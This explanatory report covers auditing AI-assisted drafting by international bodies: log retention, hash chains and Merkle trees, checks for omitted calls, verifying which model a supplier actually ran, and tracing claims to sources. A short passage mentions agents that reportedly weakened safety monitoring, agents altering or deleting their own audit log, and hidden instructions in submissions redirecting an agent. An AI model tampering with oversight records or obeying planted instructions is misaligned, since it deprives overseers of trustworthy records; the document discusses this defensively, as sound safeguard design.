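Even then the Act would probably not cover the submissions example. Annex III includes AI that helps courts to research facts and law, which could matter to a tribunal, but it does not mention summarising states' positions for negotiators. International organisations also have immunities that make EU law hard to enforce against them. A secretariat can still borrow from the Act in its contracts, but it would have to add a requirement to protect the log against later changes, which the Article lacks, and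 to keep the log for longer than six months, because states may argue about a document for years.

### How long to keep it

The main reason to delete a log is privacy. Prompts can contain names, business secrets or a delegation's draft position, and the longer an institution holds them, the more chances there are for a leak. Storage costs little, since at 50 kilobytes each the 300 entries would fill 15 megabytes, about as much as a few photographs.

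Two documents give different retention periods for GPT@EC. The European Ombudsman's record, last updated in November 2025, gives 90 days for users' interactions. In May 2026, the EDPS listed one year for the audit log and two years for billing data. The documents may describe different stores of data, or the Commission may have lengthened the period after the trial.

The evaluator case helps show whether such periods are long enough. According to the European Ombudsman's case file, the complaint is dated 14 October 2025, 23 months after the application deadline of 8 November 2023. The table applies each period to a hypothetical record made on the day of the deadline.

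| Period | The record would disappear on |
|---|---|
| 90 days (GPT@EC interactions in the Ombudsman's trial) | 6 February 2024 |
| Six months (AI Act minimum) | 8 May 2024 |
| One year (GPT@EC audit log) | 8 November 2024 |
| Two years (GPT@EC billing data) | 8 November 2025 |

Only the billing data would still have existed at the time of the complaint, and they would have been deleted 25 days later, before the Ombudsman opened the inquiry in February 2026. Billing data contain the number of tokens a user sent and received, so they could have shown that somebody used the tool heavily, but not what they asked. The real reviews came somewhat after the deadline, so each deletion date would have been a little later, but the prompts would still have been deleted before the complaint.

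The company was not especially slow, since applicants must first receive a result, then ask the agency for an explanation, and only then turn to an outside body. Disputes over a negotiated text can take longer, because a state may notice a misreported position only when another state relies on it at the next conference. How long a log is kept should therefore depend on what happens to the document. In the submissions example, a sensible rule would be to keep the full log until three years after states have adopted or abandoned the text that drew on the synthesis. The three years are a judgement, chosen to outlast a complaint like the Polish company's. Any complaint should stop deletion of the entries it concerns.

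The log must also remain readable. GPT@EC encrypts prompts and responses, and according to the EDPS nobody, including the system's administrators, can see them in clear text. The European Ombudsman mentions strict management of the encryption keys and a record of every access to them, which suggests that somebody can use a key under some procedure. An institution should test that procedure on a harmless entry before a dispute arises. It must also keep the keys for as long as it keeps the log, because losing them has the same effect as deleting the entries.

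### Making later changes detectable

In the submissions example, the secretariat holds the log and would also be embarrassed by a complaint. In an ordinary database, an administrator could change "opposes" in entry 137 without leaving a trace. A tamper-evident log allows others to discover such a change, though it does not prevent one.

The basic tool is a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short string of fixed length, called its hash. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always produces 32 bytes, usually written as 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Anyone can repeat the calculation and get the same result, but nobody has published a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash. If the hash of a log entry matches one taken earlier, the entry has not changed.

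A separate hash for each entry would not help much, since whoever changes an entry can replace its hash too. So the software chains the entries together by including the previous hash in each calculation:

hash of entry 137 = SHA-256(contents of entry 137 + hash of entry 136).

If someone changes entry 137, its hash no longer matches the one used to calculate the hash of entry 138. Each later hash also depends on the one before it, so a forger who wants to hide the change must recalculate all 164 hashes from entry 137 to entry 300. A computer can do that in well under a second, so a chain kept entirely within the secretariat gives little protection against tampering by the secretariat itself.

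To protect the log from forgery, the last hash has to be kept somewhere the secretariat cannot change it. If every delegation has received the hash of entry 300, a forger who changes an earlier entry and recalculates the chain will get a different hash for entry 300, and any delegation can see the mismatch.

With the chain, a state that wants to check entry 137 against the final hash needs the contents of all 163 later entries, including what other states submitted. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this. The software hashes each of the 300 entries, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives 150 new hashes. It pairs and hashes those to get 75. If a row has an odd number of hashes, the last one moves up unchanged. The next rows have 38, 19, 10, 5, 3 and 2 hashes, and the last has a single hash, called the root, which depends on every entry.

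To check entry 137, the state needs the entry itself, the published root and nine other hashes. It combines them one at a time:

| Step | Hash supplied by the secretariat covers | The state can now calculate the hash for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Entry 138 | Entries 137–138 |
| 2 | Entries 139–140 | Entries 137–140 |
| 3 | Entries 141–144 | Entries 137–144 |
| 4 | Entries 129–136 | Entries 129–144 |
| 5 | Entries 145–160 | Entries 129–160 |
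| 6 | Entries 161–192 | Entries 129–192 |
| 7 | Entries 193–256 | Entries 129–256 |
| 8 | Entries 1–128 | Entries 1–256 |
| 9 | Entries 257–300 | All 300 entries |

If the last result equals the published root, entry 137 was in the log, with exactly these contents, when the secretariat published the root. The nine hashes take up 9 × 32 = 288 bytes, and no entry needs more than nine. A log of a million entries would need only 20, because each additional hash doubles the number of entries covered. Public logs of the certificates that identify secure websites have used Merkle trees for over a decade, so a secretariat can reuse their software.

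The state cannot read other states' entries. In step 1 it receives the hash of entry 138, which does not reveal the entry's text but would let someone who guessed the whole entry confirm the guess. The software can prevent this by adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it.

The root should appear where everyone sees the same value. Otherwise a secretariat could keep two versions of its log and give different delegations different roots. The cover of the synthesis would work well because delegations can easily compare copies. A root also protects the log only from the moment it is published. If the work takes three weeks and the secretariat publishes nothing until the end, it could alter the log undetected throughout that time. Sending the latest hash of the chain to all delegations every evening would reduce that period to a day.

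Hashes also reduce the conflict between retention and privacy. When the secretariat deletes the contents of the log, it can keep the 300 hashes, which together take up 9,600 bytes. A state that saved its own copy of entry 137 could still prove years later that the copy is genuine. If researchers find a weakness in SHA-256 before the contents are deleted, the secretariat can hash the log again with a stronger function and publish a new root, but it must do so before anyone can exploit the weakness.

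### Finding what the log leaves out

A Merkle tree protects only the entries that went into it. Suppose a staff member dislikes the first summary of submission 137 and repeats the call until the fifth attempt produces milder wording. If the log contains only that fifth attempt, its 300 entries still give a valid root, and every state's check succeeds. An auditor would see one ordinary call and could not tell that the staff member had discarded four earlier summaries.

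The first remedy is to send all requests through a single gateway, a server that holds the institution's only password for the model. The gateway logs each request, forwards it to the model and logs the answer. Because the supplier rejects requests without the password, staff cannot use the institution's account any other way. GPT@EC already works much like this. Users sign in with their EU account and choose among models that run on the Commission's servers or with cloud suppliers, but the logs stay in the Commission's data centre.

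The gateway should also give each call a number before forwarding it. The four discarded attempts would then have their own entries, and removing those entries would leave gaps in the numbering. But whoever runs the gateway could remove the entries and renumber the rest before the next hash goes out, so the auditor needs a count of the calls from someone else.

An auditor can check the log against the supplier's bill. Suppose the log adds up to 2.6 million tokens and the bill to 3.1 million. At about 10,000 tokens a submission, the missing 500,000 would be enough to run about fifty submissions again. There may be an innocent reason, such as the software repeating failed calls, but the secretariat should have to give it. The comparison is more useful where the supplier keeps no copy of the text. Under the GPT@EC contracts, according to EDPS, cloud suppliers store neither prompts nor answers.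 This protects confidentiality, but it leaves the Commission's log as the only full record, and token counts as one of the few things an auditor could compare it with.

None of these measures covers AI use through private accounts. A drafter can photograph a submission with a phone, have a consumer chatbot summarise it and type the result into the synthesis. The gateway does not record this, and blocking chatbots on the office network does not affect the phone. Outside experts are even harder to cover because they work on their own computers. In the evaluator case, the experts had used third-party AI systems, so even a complete and permanent log of GPT@EC would not have recorded that use.

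An institution can still make private use less likely and easier to notice. The easiest step is to offer an approved tool good enough that people have little reason to use another, and to give outside experts accounts on it. The people who draft a document can also sign a statement that they used no other AI system. Someone willing to lie will still sign, but if the lie is discovered, the institution can act on a false statement more easily than on a breach of guidance. The document's editing history may also offer clues. If 500 words were pasted in at once and match no logged output, an auditor can reasonably ask the author where they came from, though the author may have written them in another file.

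After all this, an auditor can report finding no sign of AI use outside the log, but not that there was none, because no log can support that claim.

### Keeping the AI system away from its own log

The people running the system may have a motive to change the log. The AI system may also be able to change it if it works as an agent, meaning a model that carries out a task in many steps and can use tools such as a file system. A secretariat might ask an agent to open the 240 files, summarise them, merge the results and save a draft of the synthesis. If the agent can write to the folder that holds the log, it can alter the log.

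An agent could damage the log without intending to deceive anyone. If told to clear temporary files before finishing, it might delete the log along with them. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring while carrying out routine instructions. If an agent with write access to the log also reads documents from outsiders, any of the 240 participants could alter the log by hiding an instruction in a submission.

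The gateway should write the log from outside the agent, using an account whose password the agent never receives. The storage should refuse to overwrite or delete an entry before its retention period ends, and a second organisation should receive a copy at least daily. An agent may make hundreds of calls to complete one request, so the gateway has to record every call and every use of a tool. The secretariat should not rely on the agent's own description of its work instead, because that description is also model output and can be wrong.

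A secretariat can test the arrangement before relying on it by giving a technician the agent's exact permissions and asking them to delete entry 137.

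## Confirming which model produced an output

In the submissions example, the log entry for call 137 includes a model version, but the gateway copied that name from the supplier. If the supplier was running a different model that morning, the entry is wrong, and making the log tamper-evident doesn't reveal the error because it only exposes changes made after the entry was recorded.

### How a name and a model come apart

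Some model names do not refer to one fixed model. According to AI Central's *Nothing Lasts Forever* (2026), Anthropic's version names refer to frozen snapshots, whereas OpenAI's Sol, Terra and Luna are capability tiers, and OpenAI can replace the model behind a tier without renaming it. Suppliers also make changes without announcing them. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes, found through hourly checks of 189 commercial model services over more than four months. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because anyone can download their weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

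Suppliers can save money by compressing a model. One method, quantization, stores each weight in fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, so the model needs about a quarter of the memory but gives slightly different answers. A supplier may also edit the model's hidden standing instructions, or send requests to a cheaper or less busy model. Faults can also change a model's answers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks and kept the model from choosing its most likely tokens, so that Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions.

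Buying through a reseller adds another party who can substitute a model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined resellers that offer well-known models without documenting where their access comes from, and found 17 of them in use across 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints (the addresses software sends requests to) from three resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82 per cent through Google and about 37 per cent through the resellers. An outside expert in a country the official suppliers do not serve might well use such a reseller and declare "Gemini" in good faith.

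Asking a model to identify itself does not confirm which model it is. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models could usually name their family and developer, but gave reliable answers about their size or compression less than 5 per cent of the time. A hidden instruction beginning "You are LLaMA" often made other models misstate even their family.

### Naming a fixed version in the contract

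The easiest protection is a contract that names a dated version of the model and forbids the supplier from replacing it. The contract should also fix the numerical precision, so that compressing the model counts as a breach, require notice of any change to hidden instructions, and forbid routing requests to other models. The institution will need to do some negotiating to get these terms, and will have to change versions when the supplier retires the one named.

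A contract clause specifying the model gives an auditor a standard to check against, but it produces no evidence of which model ran, so the institution still has to trust the supplier completely. If the contract specifies only "the supplier's current model", an auditor who discovers that the supplier switched models after the 180th call has not found a breach.

### Comparing outputs with a reference copy

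An auditor who has a trusted copy of the model can test statistically whether a service behaves like it. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) sent 20 to 25 prompts to both the trusted copy and the service, repeating each prompt about ten times. Their test counts the positions at which two answers have the same character or token. If answers from the same source match more often than answers from different sources, the service is probably running something different. To check whether chance could explain the gap, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sources many times and see how often a gap at least as large appears.

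In simulations, the test used by Gao and colleagues had a median 77.4 per cent chance of detecting a change such as compression. They then applied it to 31 endpoints at which nine companies offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Only two of the companies had disclosed any optimisation that alters the output.

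A supplier can defeat this test by substituting another model only some of the time. When Cai and colleagues took 20 per cent of the answers from a compressed model, the test did no better than chance. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's style could not tell compressed models from the originals. Compression also barely changed scores on exam-style benchmarks. One large Llama model scored 78.17 on a test of general knowledge before compression and 77.84 after. A dishonest supplier can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model, so an auditor should write prompts that resemble the institution's real work.

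Tests can also wrongly accuse honest suppliers. *AgentProv* (2026) shows that a supplier's hidden instructions alone can make a text-based test report a substitution. TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) tries to allow for this. It calculates how improbable each answer is under the trusted copy, corrects for shifts that affect all answers alike, such as those caused by hidden instructions or a different temperature, and counts the answers that remain unusually improbable. An audit took 200 requests and cost less than $0.16. Across 26 honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9 per cent. Two older tests, adjusted to tolerate the same honest variation, never detected a 10 per cent substitution. The table gives *API-TAIL*'s chance of detecting one, with ranges across models and request settings.

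| What the supplier substitutes | In 5% of answers | In 10% | In 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model from another family | 54–96% | 99–100% | 100% |
| A cheaper model from the same family | 23–95% | 73–100% | 98–100% |
| The previous release of the same model | 0–19% | 0–69% | 7–98% |

A model's previous release is the hardest substitute to notice, and a supplier could accidentally serve it by updating some servers later than others.

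All these tests examine the service only on the day of the test. Zhang and colleagues point out that a service that passes in one period may change afterwards. A secretariat that wants this evidence has to collect it during drafting, perhaps by running a small batch of test prompts every evening, because a test run after a complaint can't confirm which model was in use when the text was drafted.

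### Replaying the call

Replay checks the actual model calls used for the document. The auditor sends the logged prompt through the model again with the same settings and compares the result with the logged output. Randomness can make the two differ even when the model is the same. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token, doesn't fully prevent this. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers when sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

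The differences come from rounding. If a computer that keeps only three digits adds 0.4 to 100 three times, it gets 100, because it rounds each 100.4 back to 100. If it first adds the three 0.4s together, it gets 1.2, and then 101. Model servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and they add numbers in whatever order is fastest for a batch of that size, so the numbers computed for one request depend slightly on how busy the server is. This usually doesn't change the answer, but when two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer continues from a different word. The substance of the answer can change too. When Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, changed only the load on a server, the model's answers changed on 33 of 1,319 mathematics problems.

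Thinking Machines Lab solved the problem by fixing the order of the additions regardless of batch size, after which all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the fix raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds. *LLM-42* (2026) reported a larger slowdown, in which one request that needed repeatable output cut the speed of the entire batch by 56 per cent. The slowdown has since become much smaller. Xin and colleagues served repeatable answers at 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the repeatable modes built into two common serving programs. An institution that runs its own model now has little reason not to use a repeatable mode, but it must also record its hardware and software versions, because answers are guaranteed to repeat only on the same versions.

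An auditor usually has different equipment from the supplier's. When Cai and colleagues compared several commercial services with their own copies of two models at temperature zero, none of the answers to 100 prompts matched exactly. Karvonen and colleagues therefore measure how large the disagreement is. Their method uses the fact that a model's randomness comes from a seed, a starting number from which software calculates all the "random" numbers. For each candidate token, many serving programs calculate

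total = the model's score + temperature × random number,

and choose the highest total. An auditor who knows the seed can recreate the random numbers. The auditor feeds the logged prompt and answer through the trusted copy and checks, at each token, how far the logged choice falls below the copy's own favourite.

Suppose the copy's highest-scoring word in the summary of submission 137 is "opposes", with a total of 21.3 (the numbers are invented). If the logged word is "rejects", with a total of 21.2, rounding could explain the difference. If the logged word is "welcomes", with a total of 14.0, then the model, the prompt, the settings or the log entry must have been different.

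In the experiments, over 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly when the supplier had followed the specification. The method detected compression to 4 bits within 300 tokens, which is less than one summary in the submissions example, but needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect compression of only the model's working memory. When it had to tolerate several kinds of hardware, it could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0 for one model. Checking a finished answer by replay takes less computing than writing one, and the auditor does not have to trust the supplier's account. However, replay requires the model's weights and the seed. Entry 137 should record the seed but does not.

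### Attestation and cryptographic proof

Secure hardware can provide evidence of which model a machine ran. Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's operator cannot alter unnoticed. The hardware takes a hash of what runs there and signs it with a key from the manufacturer. An auditor compares the signed hash with the hash of the approved software and weights. When Cai and colleagues tested a small Llama model on one Nvidia chip, the secure mode reduced throughput by 15 per cent with a single request and by under 3 per cent with 64 at once.

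This works for closed models too, because a hash does not reveal the weights. The auditor must trust the chip maker instead of the supplier, and somebody has to inspect the software and confirm which hash belongs to which version. The supplier must also agree to offer the service, so an institution should ask for it in the tender.

Suppliers could instead save a small fingerprint of the model's internal calculations with each answer. An auditor with the model's weights could then recompute the fingerprint to check it. *TOPLOC* (2025) needs only 258 bytes per 32 tokens, and it detected every change of model, prompt or precision in its own tests. Karvonen and colleagues found that it missed subtler compression. They also point out that such a fingerprint cannot show that the model wrote the text, because a supplier could write any text, run it through the right model and save a genuine fingerprint.

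A zero-knowledge proof is the strongest evidence. It lets anyone confirm mathematically that a particular model produced an answer, without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker. But it is very slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights, so a 500-token summary would take about 15 days. *TensorCommitments* (2026) puts the time at minutes per query, still with a huge amount of extra computing. At that speed, an institution could conceivably demand a proof for one disputed summary, but hardly for routine work.

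### Open and closed models, and what retirement takes away

An institution that runs an open-weight model itself can record the hash of the weights in every log entry and keep the weights file for as long as the log. An inspector given a copy of the file can then replay any call and study the model's internals. The institution has to pay for the hardware and for staff who can run it. Suspicion also shifts to the secretariat, which controls the machine and could run a different model, so the inspector should replay the calls on other equipment. An intermediate option is to rent an open-weight model from a cloud company. Gao and colleagues found that such companies sometimes don't serve the published weights, but an auditor can at least compare the company's answers with those of a downloaded copy.

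When an institution uses a closed model over the internet, the auditor has no copy of the model to compare with, but can still compare the service with its own earlier behaviour. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a way to do this that needs only the service's text output and costs a thirtieth as much as alternatives, and reports a trial on 131 endpoints. Such monitoring can show that something changed during drafting, but not that the service was running the right model at the start. Only the supplier can replay the calls against the model's weights, so the contract should require it to do so for calls the auditor chooses.

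Even that may become impossible when the supplier retires a closed model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* states that requests to a retired model fail. Its newest general model, Claude Fable 5.2, will stay available until at least 9 November 2027. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) lists 11 December 2026 as the date OpenAI withdraws GPT-5 and o3 from its programming interface. It lists 14 January 2027 for snapshots of GPT-4o, the model named in the European Ombudsman's record of its GPT@EC trial. A complaint made as late as the Polish grant applicant's could easily concern a model that is no longer available.

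Google's approach is riskier for an audit. According to TecAdmin, Google scheduled requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash to go automatically to newer models from 1 December 2026. If a request fails, the auditor can see that the model is gone, but a rerouted request returns a fluent answer from another model, and the auditor might blame the secretariat when it doesn't match the original output. The auditor should therefore check the models' retirement dates before rerunning any requests.

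Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It hopes to make past models available again but has not promised to. Preserved weights don't help an auditor who cannot run them, so a secretariat should ask its supplier for a narrower promise that is easier to keep, which is to rerun specified calls in an inspector's presence for as long as the secretariat keeps the log.

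### Replaying the submissions example

If the secretariat used an open-weight model, the inspector should replay all 300 calls. The log totals 2.6 million tokens, and Karvonen and colleagues price running a model at a few dollars per million tokens, so the replay would cost around ten dollars.

With a closed model, each replay needs the supplier's cooperation, so the inspector has to choose which calls to replay. The inspector should start with any call behind a disputed passage, such as call 137 for paragraph 44, and the merging calls that used its output. The other merging calls should be checked at a higher rate than the rest, because a fault there can affect many states at once. The inspector should also draw a random sample, but only after the secretariat has published the root of its log, so that nobody can prepare the selected entries in advance. If the supplier had sent 60 of the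 300 calls to another model, 20 random replays would include at least one of them 99 per cent of the time. If it had sent only 3 elsewhere, 20 replays would include one just 19 per cent of the time, and the inspector would need about 190 for a 95 per cent chance. A modest sample is therefore likely to catch systematic substitution but miss isolated cases. The secretariat should arrange these replays in the week it issues the synthesis, while the model is certain to be available.

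A mismatch is a reason to investigate, and the pattern across calls suggests where to look.

| What the replays show | Likely explanation | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Wording departs where two tokens were nearly tied | Rounding | Nothing, unless the meaning changed |
| Large gaps in one call | The log lacks part of the prompt, or someone altered the output before the hash went out | The original document and the supplier's token count for that call |
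| Large gaps in every call after a certain point | The supplier changed the model or its hidden instructions | The supplier's release records |
| Large gaps scattered through the log | Some requests went to another model | The supplier's routing records |

If the supplier switched models once, the inspector can find the switch by repeatedly halving the range of calls where it could have happened. If call 150 matches, the switch came later, so the inspector replays call 225 next. This takes at most nine replays.

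Where the supplier offers no seed, one replay of call 137 proves little, because the wording can vary at a temperature of 0.2. The inspector can repeat the call twenty times and count the summaries in which the state opposes a binding target. Suppose the logged output described the state as a supporter and none of the twenty repeats did. If the model gave that answer 15 times in 100, it would be absent from all twenty repeats only about 4 per cent of the time, so the inspector would have reason to ask the supplier for an explanation. If all twenty repeats agreed with the log, a substitution would be less likely, but the summary could still be wrong, because a model can make the same mistake every time.

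## Tracing each claim to its source

A replay can confirm that the expected model wrote "The state opposes a binding target". To find out whether the state opposes one, an auditor has to read submission 137. Checking 600 claims against 240 submissions is practical only if somebody has recorded which passage each claim came from. A claim's provenance is the documented path back to the sources and steps that produced it.

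### The path of one sentence

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has published a standard called PROV for describing such paths. *PROV Model Primer* (Gil and Miles, 2013) explains its three basic terms. An entity is any kind of thing, such as a document, a chart or a sentence. An activity uses existing entities and generates new ones. An agent is a person, an organisation or a piece of software with some responsibility for an activity. Every revision counts as a new entity, so the record keeps the wording from both before and after an edit.

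The table follows the disputed sentence in paragraph 44 of the submissions example. Each activity uses the entity in the row above.

| Entity | Activity that generated it | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Submission 137, French original | Drafting and filing | The state's delegation |
| Submission 137 without its annex | Shortening to fit the size limit | The secretariat's software |
| Summary: "The state opposes a binding target" | Model call 137 | The language model, at the request of account 0412 |
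| Draft paragraph 44, with the same wording | Merging call 268 | The language model, at the request of account 0412 |
| Paragraph 44 with "has reservations about" | Edit on 16 April | Account 0388 |
| Paragraph 44 as issued | Approval on 17 April | Account 0231, on behalf of the secretariat |

A delegate with a complaint reads the table from the bottom up to find where the meaning changes, which here is the edit of 16 April. In the primer's example, a blogger who suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime figures similarly follows the record back to the company that drew the chart, the employee who compiled it and the government data he used. The newspaper, the chart company and the agency each supplied their part of the record. International bodies also need records that several organizations contribute to, because one body's synthesis often becomes another body's source.

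A PROV record does not establish that a claim is correct. In PROV, one entity derives from another if its existence or content is at least partly due to the other, so an inaccurate summary derives from its source just as a faithful one does. An auditor can use the record to find the right page of submission 137, but still has to read that page to check the claim.

Content credentials have the same limit. These are signed provenance records attached to a file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media organisations, maintains the standard for them. When a program saves a photograph, video or PDF, it can add statements such as which software made the file and whether generative AI was used. It adds a hash of the content and signs the statements and hash together with a private key. Anyone can then check that the holder of that key signed the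 statements and that nobody has altered the file since.

This would protect delegations against a forged synthesis just before a vote. But the signature on the genuine synthesis would still be valid if paragraph 44 misstated the state's position, because it covers the file's contents whether or not they are true. The signer can also sign a false statement about AI use. Missing credentials prove little, since they aren't copied when someone pastes the text into a new document.

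### Building a claim-to-source table

To check whether the synthesis is right, staff need a table that links its claims to the submissions. They begin by splitting the text into claims small enough to be true or false on their own. "Eleven states, most of them small islands, opposed a binding target because of its cost" contains three claims. The submissions might show that eleven states opposed the target but not that cost was their reason.

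Staff then link each claim to a passage, giving the page and the exact words in the original language. A reference at the end of a paragraph is too vague because it doesn't show which sentences it supports. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) studied reports by deep research agents, AI systems that search the web and write up what they find with citations. The software used in the study had to assume that a citation at the end of a passage covered all the uncited sentences before it. Recording the exact words also lets a program search the submission for them and reject any quotation that isn't there.

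Next, someone reads the passage and records whether it supports the claim fully, partly or not at all. Finally, staff mark every inference, meaning a claim that appears in no source. For example, "eleven states" is an inference because no submission contains that number and someone had to count to get it.

| Claim | Source | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven states opposed a binding target | Eleven passages, listed in an attachment | Inference. Staff counted only states that rejected the target outright |
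| Most of the eleven are small islands | No submission; a UN list of small island states | Supported by an outside source |
| They opposed it because of its cost | Seven of the eleven passages mention cost | Partly supported. Should read "seven of them cited its cost" |
| One state asked for a review in 2030 | Submission 58, page 4: "une révision en 2030" | Supported |

The table also exposes contradictions within the synthesis. If submission 137 is among the eleven passages, then either the total elsewhere should have dropped to ten when account 0388 changed "opposes" to "has reservations about" in paragraph 44, or the edit was wrong. Without the table, nobody would have a reason to compare the two paragraphs.

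Some statements in a synthesis, such as the COP30 Presidency's finding of "a high degree of convergence", rest on a judgement about many passages at once. The UN's climate science panel, the IPCC, has long had a procedure for such findings. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) asks authors to give a "traceable account" of each key finding, describing in the chapter itself how they judged the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and how far it agrees. They rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high. The report's summaries cite the relevant chapter sections in curly brackets, according to IPCC text that GreenFacts reproduces.

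The two ratings would suit a synthesis of submissions. If only 30 of the 240 submissions mention a shipping levy and all 30 favour it, "broad support for a levy" is misleading. A delegate who read "high agreement, limited evidence" would know that most participants have yet to take a position. A traceable account takes more work than a link because somebody has to write out the reasoning, so the secretariat should reserve it for claims about the level of agreement.

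Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on a view once someone has expressed it, and that people stay too close to earlier versions of a text. They suggest that each author write down an assessment before the discussion starts. The same risk applies when people check a fluent AI draft. Someone who reads "the state opposes a binding target" before opening the submission will tend to find opposition in it, so it is better to read the passage and note what it says before looking at the claim.

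### Invented sources

Links catch some faults far better than others.

| Fault | Example in the synthesis | What checking the links reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | A quotation from page 9 of a submission that has six pages | The fault, immediately |
| Unsupported claim | A reference to a real page that deals with something else | The fault, once somebody reads the page |
| Unrepresentative selection | "Several states welcomed the new fund", with links to three that did, when forty rejected it | No fault, because all three links are sound |
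| Omission | No mention of a proposal that nine states made | No fault, because a missing claim has no link |

Invented sources are the easiest citation errors to detect, but official bodies have still published them. In October and November 2025, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, issued two reports that cited nonexistent sources. According to heise's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports*, researchers at Westfälische Hochschule, a German university, became suspicious when links failed to open. In one report, 26 of 492 footnotes were wrong. The address of one supposed Microsoft page contained "APT29", a name for a Russian hacker group, but Microsoft calls that group Midnight Blizzard. The agency admitted the errors and said it had used AI for "minor editorial revisions".

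The October report, *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* by Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, now ends with a change log. Its two entries, for December 2025 and January 2026, both read "References edited". Readers who relied on the first version cannot tell from the log which footnotes changed, or whether the sentences citing them are still supported. A table matching each claim to its source would have let the agency publish a list of the changed footnotes and the claims they affected.

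South Africa's draft national AI policy had the same fault, and the government withdrew it in April 2026. Semafor's *South Africa withdraws AI policy over AI-generated sources* (2026) reports that the communications minister admitted the department had failed to spot the fabricated references before releasing the draft for public comment. At least six of the 67 references were false. According to ABP Live's *South Africa Pulled Its AI Policy*, the journals were real, but their editors confirmed that the articles were not. Someone who checked only that the journals existed would have accepted all six. iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations* describes similar problems in a US government report on children's health and in the consultancy Deloitte's reports for Australia's employment department and a Canadian province.

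The scientific literature that assessment panels depend on also contains fabricated citations. CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* describes an audit, published in The Lancet, of millions of biomedical papers. It found over 4,000 citations to non-existent research in nearly 3,000 papers, and the number had grown twelvefold in three years. Maxim Topaz, who led the audit, says this happens when an author asserts a fact and then asks an AI system for a citation. Staff should therefore write each claim from a source passage, and never ask a model to find support for a claim they have already written.

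An institution should check that every reference exists, rather than checking a sample, because a program can do most of the checking. But the program must distinguish a missing source from a failed request. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of AI agents on unsolved biomedical questions, at first overcounted fabricated citations more than tenfold because the database had temporarily refused some requests and the software scored those records as missing. A person should review any source reported missing before anyone accuses the drafter of fabrication.

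### How often citations and summaries are wrong

AI systems that can search now seldom invent sources. More often, they cite a real source that does not support the claim. In *OpenBioRQ*, almost every citation existed, but 15.9 per cent of the real ones did not support the claim attached to them. An AI judge assessed this from titles and abstracts alone, so it may have wrongly rejected some papers that support the claim in their full text.

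Onweller and colleagues at the consultancy PwC found a larger gap. They gave 130 research questions to 14 models with web search and had an AI judge compare each cited fact with the linked page. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 per cent of links worked and over 80 per cent led to a page on the right topic. But the pages supported only 39 to 77 per cent of the facts, so a reader who clicks on a link and finds a relevant page still learns little about whether the claim is right. The judge also marked a fact as unsupported if the page left it uncertain, so the share of false statements is lower than these figures suggest.

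When the models cited more material, a smaller share of their facts was supported. Raising the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150 lowered that share from 79 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, though the links worked as well as before.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, looked for the step at which three open-source research systems introduce errors. In these systems, separate AI agents search, take notes and write. The researchers compared what each agent wrote with the material it had received, using 20 questions and about 200 sentences for most agents. They counted unsupported statements and missing or incomplete citations as errors.

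| System | Mistakes when handling one document | Mistakes when combining several |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | 3.8% | 31–71%, depending on the step |
| MS-Agent | 0.9% for summaries, 6.4% for extracts | 17–62% |
| TrajectoryKit | 14.9% | 50–93% |

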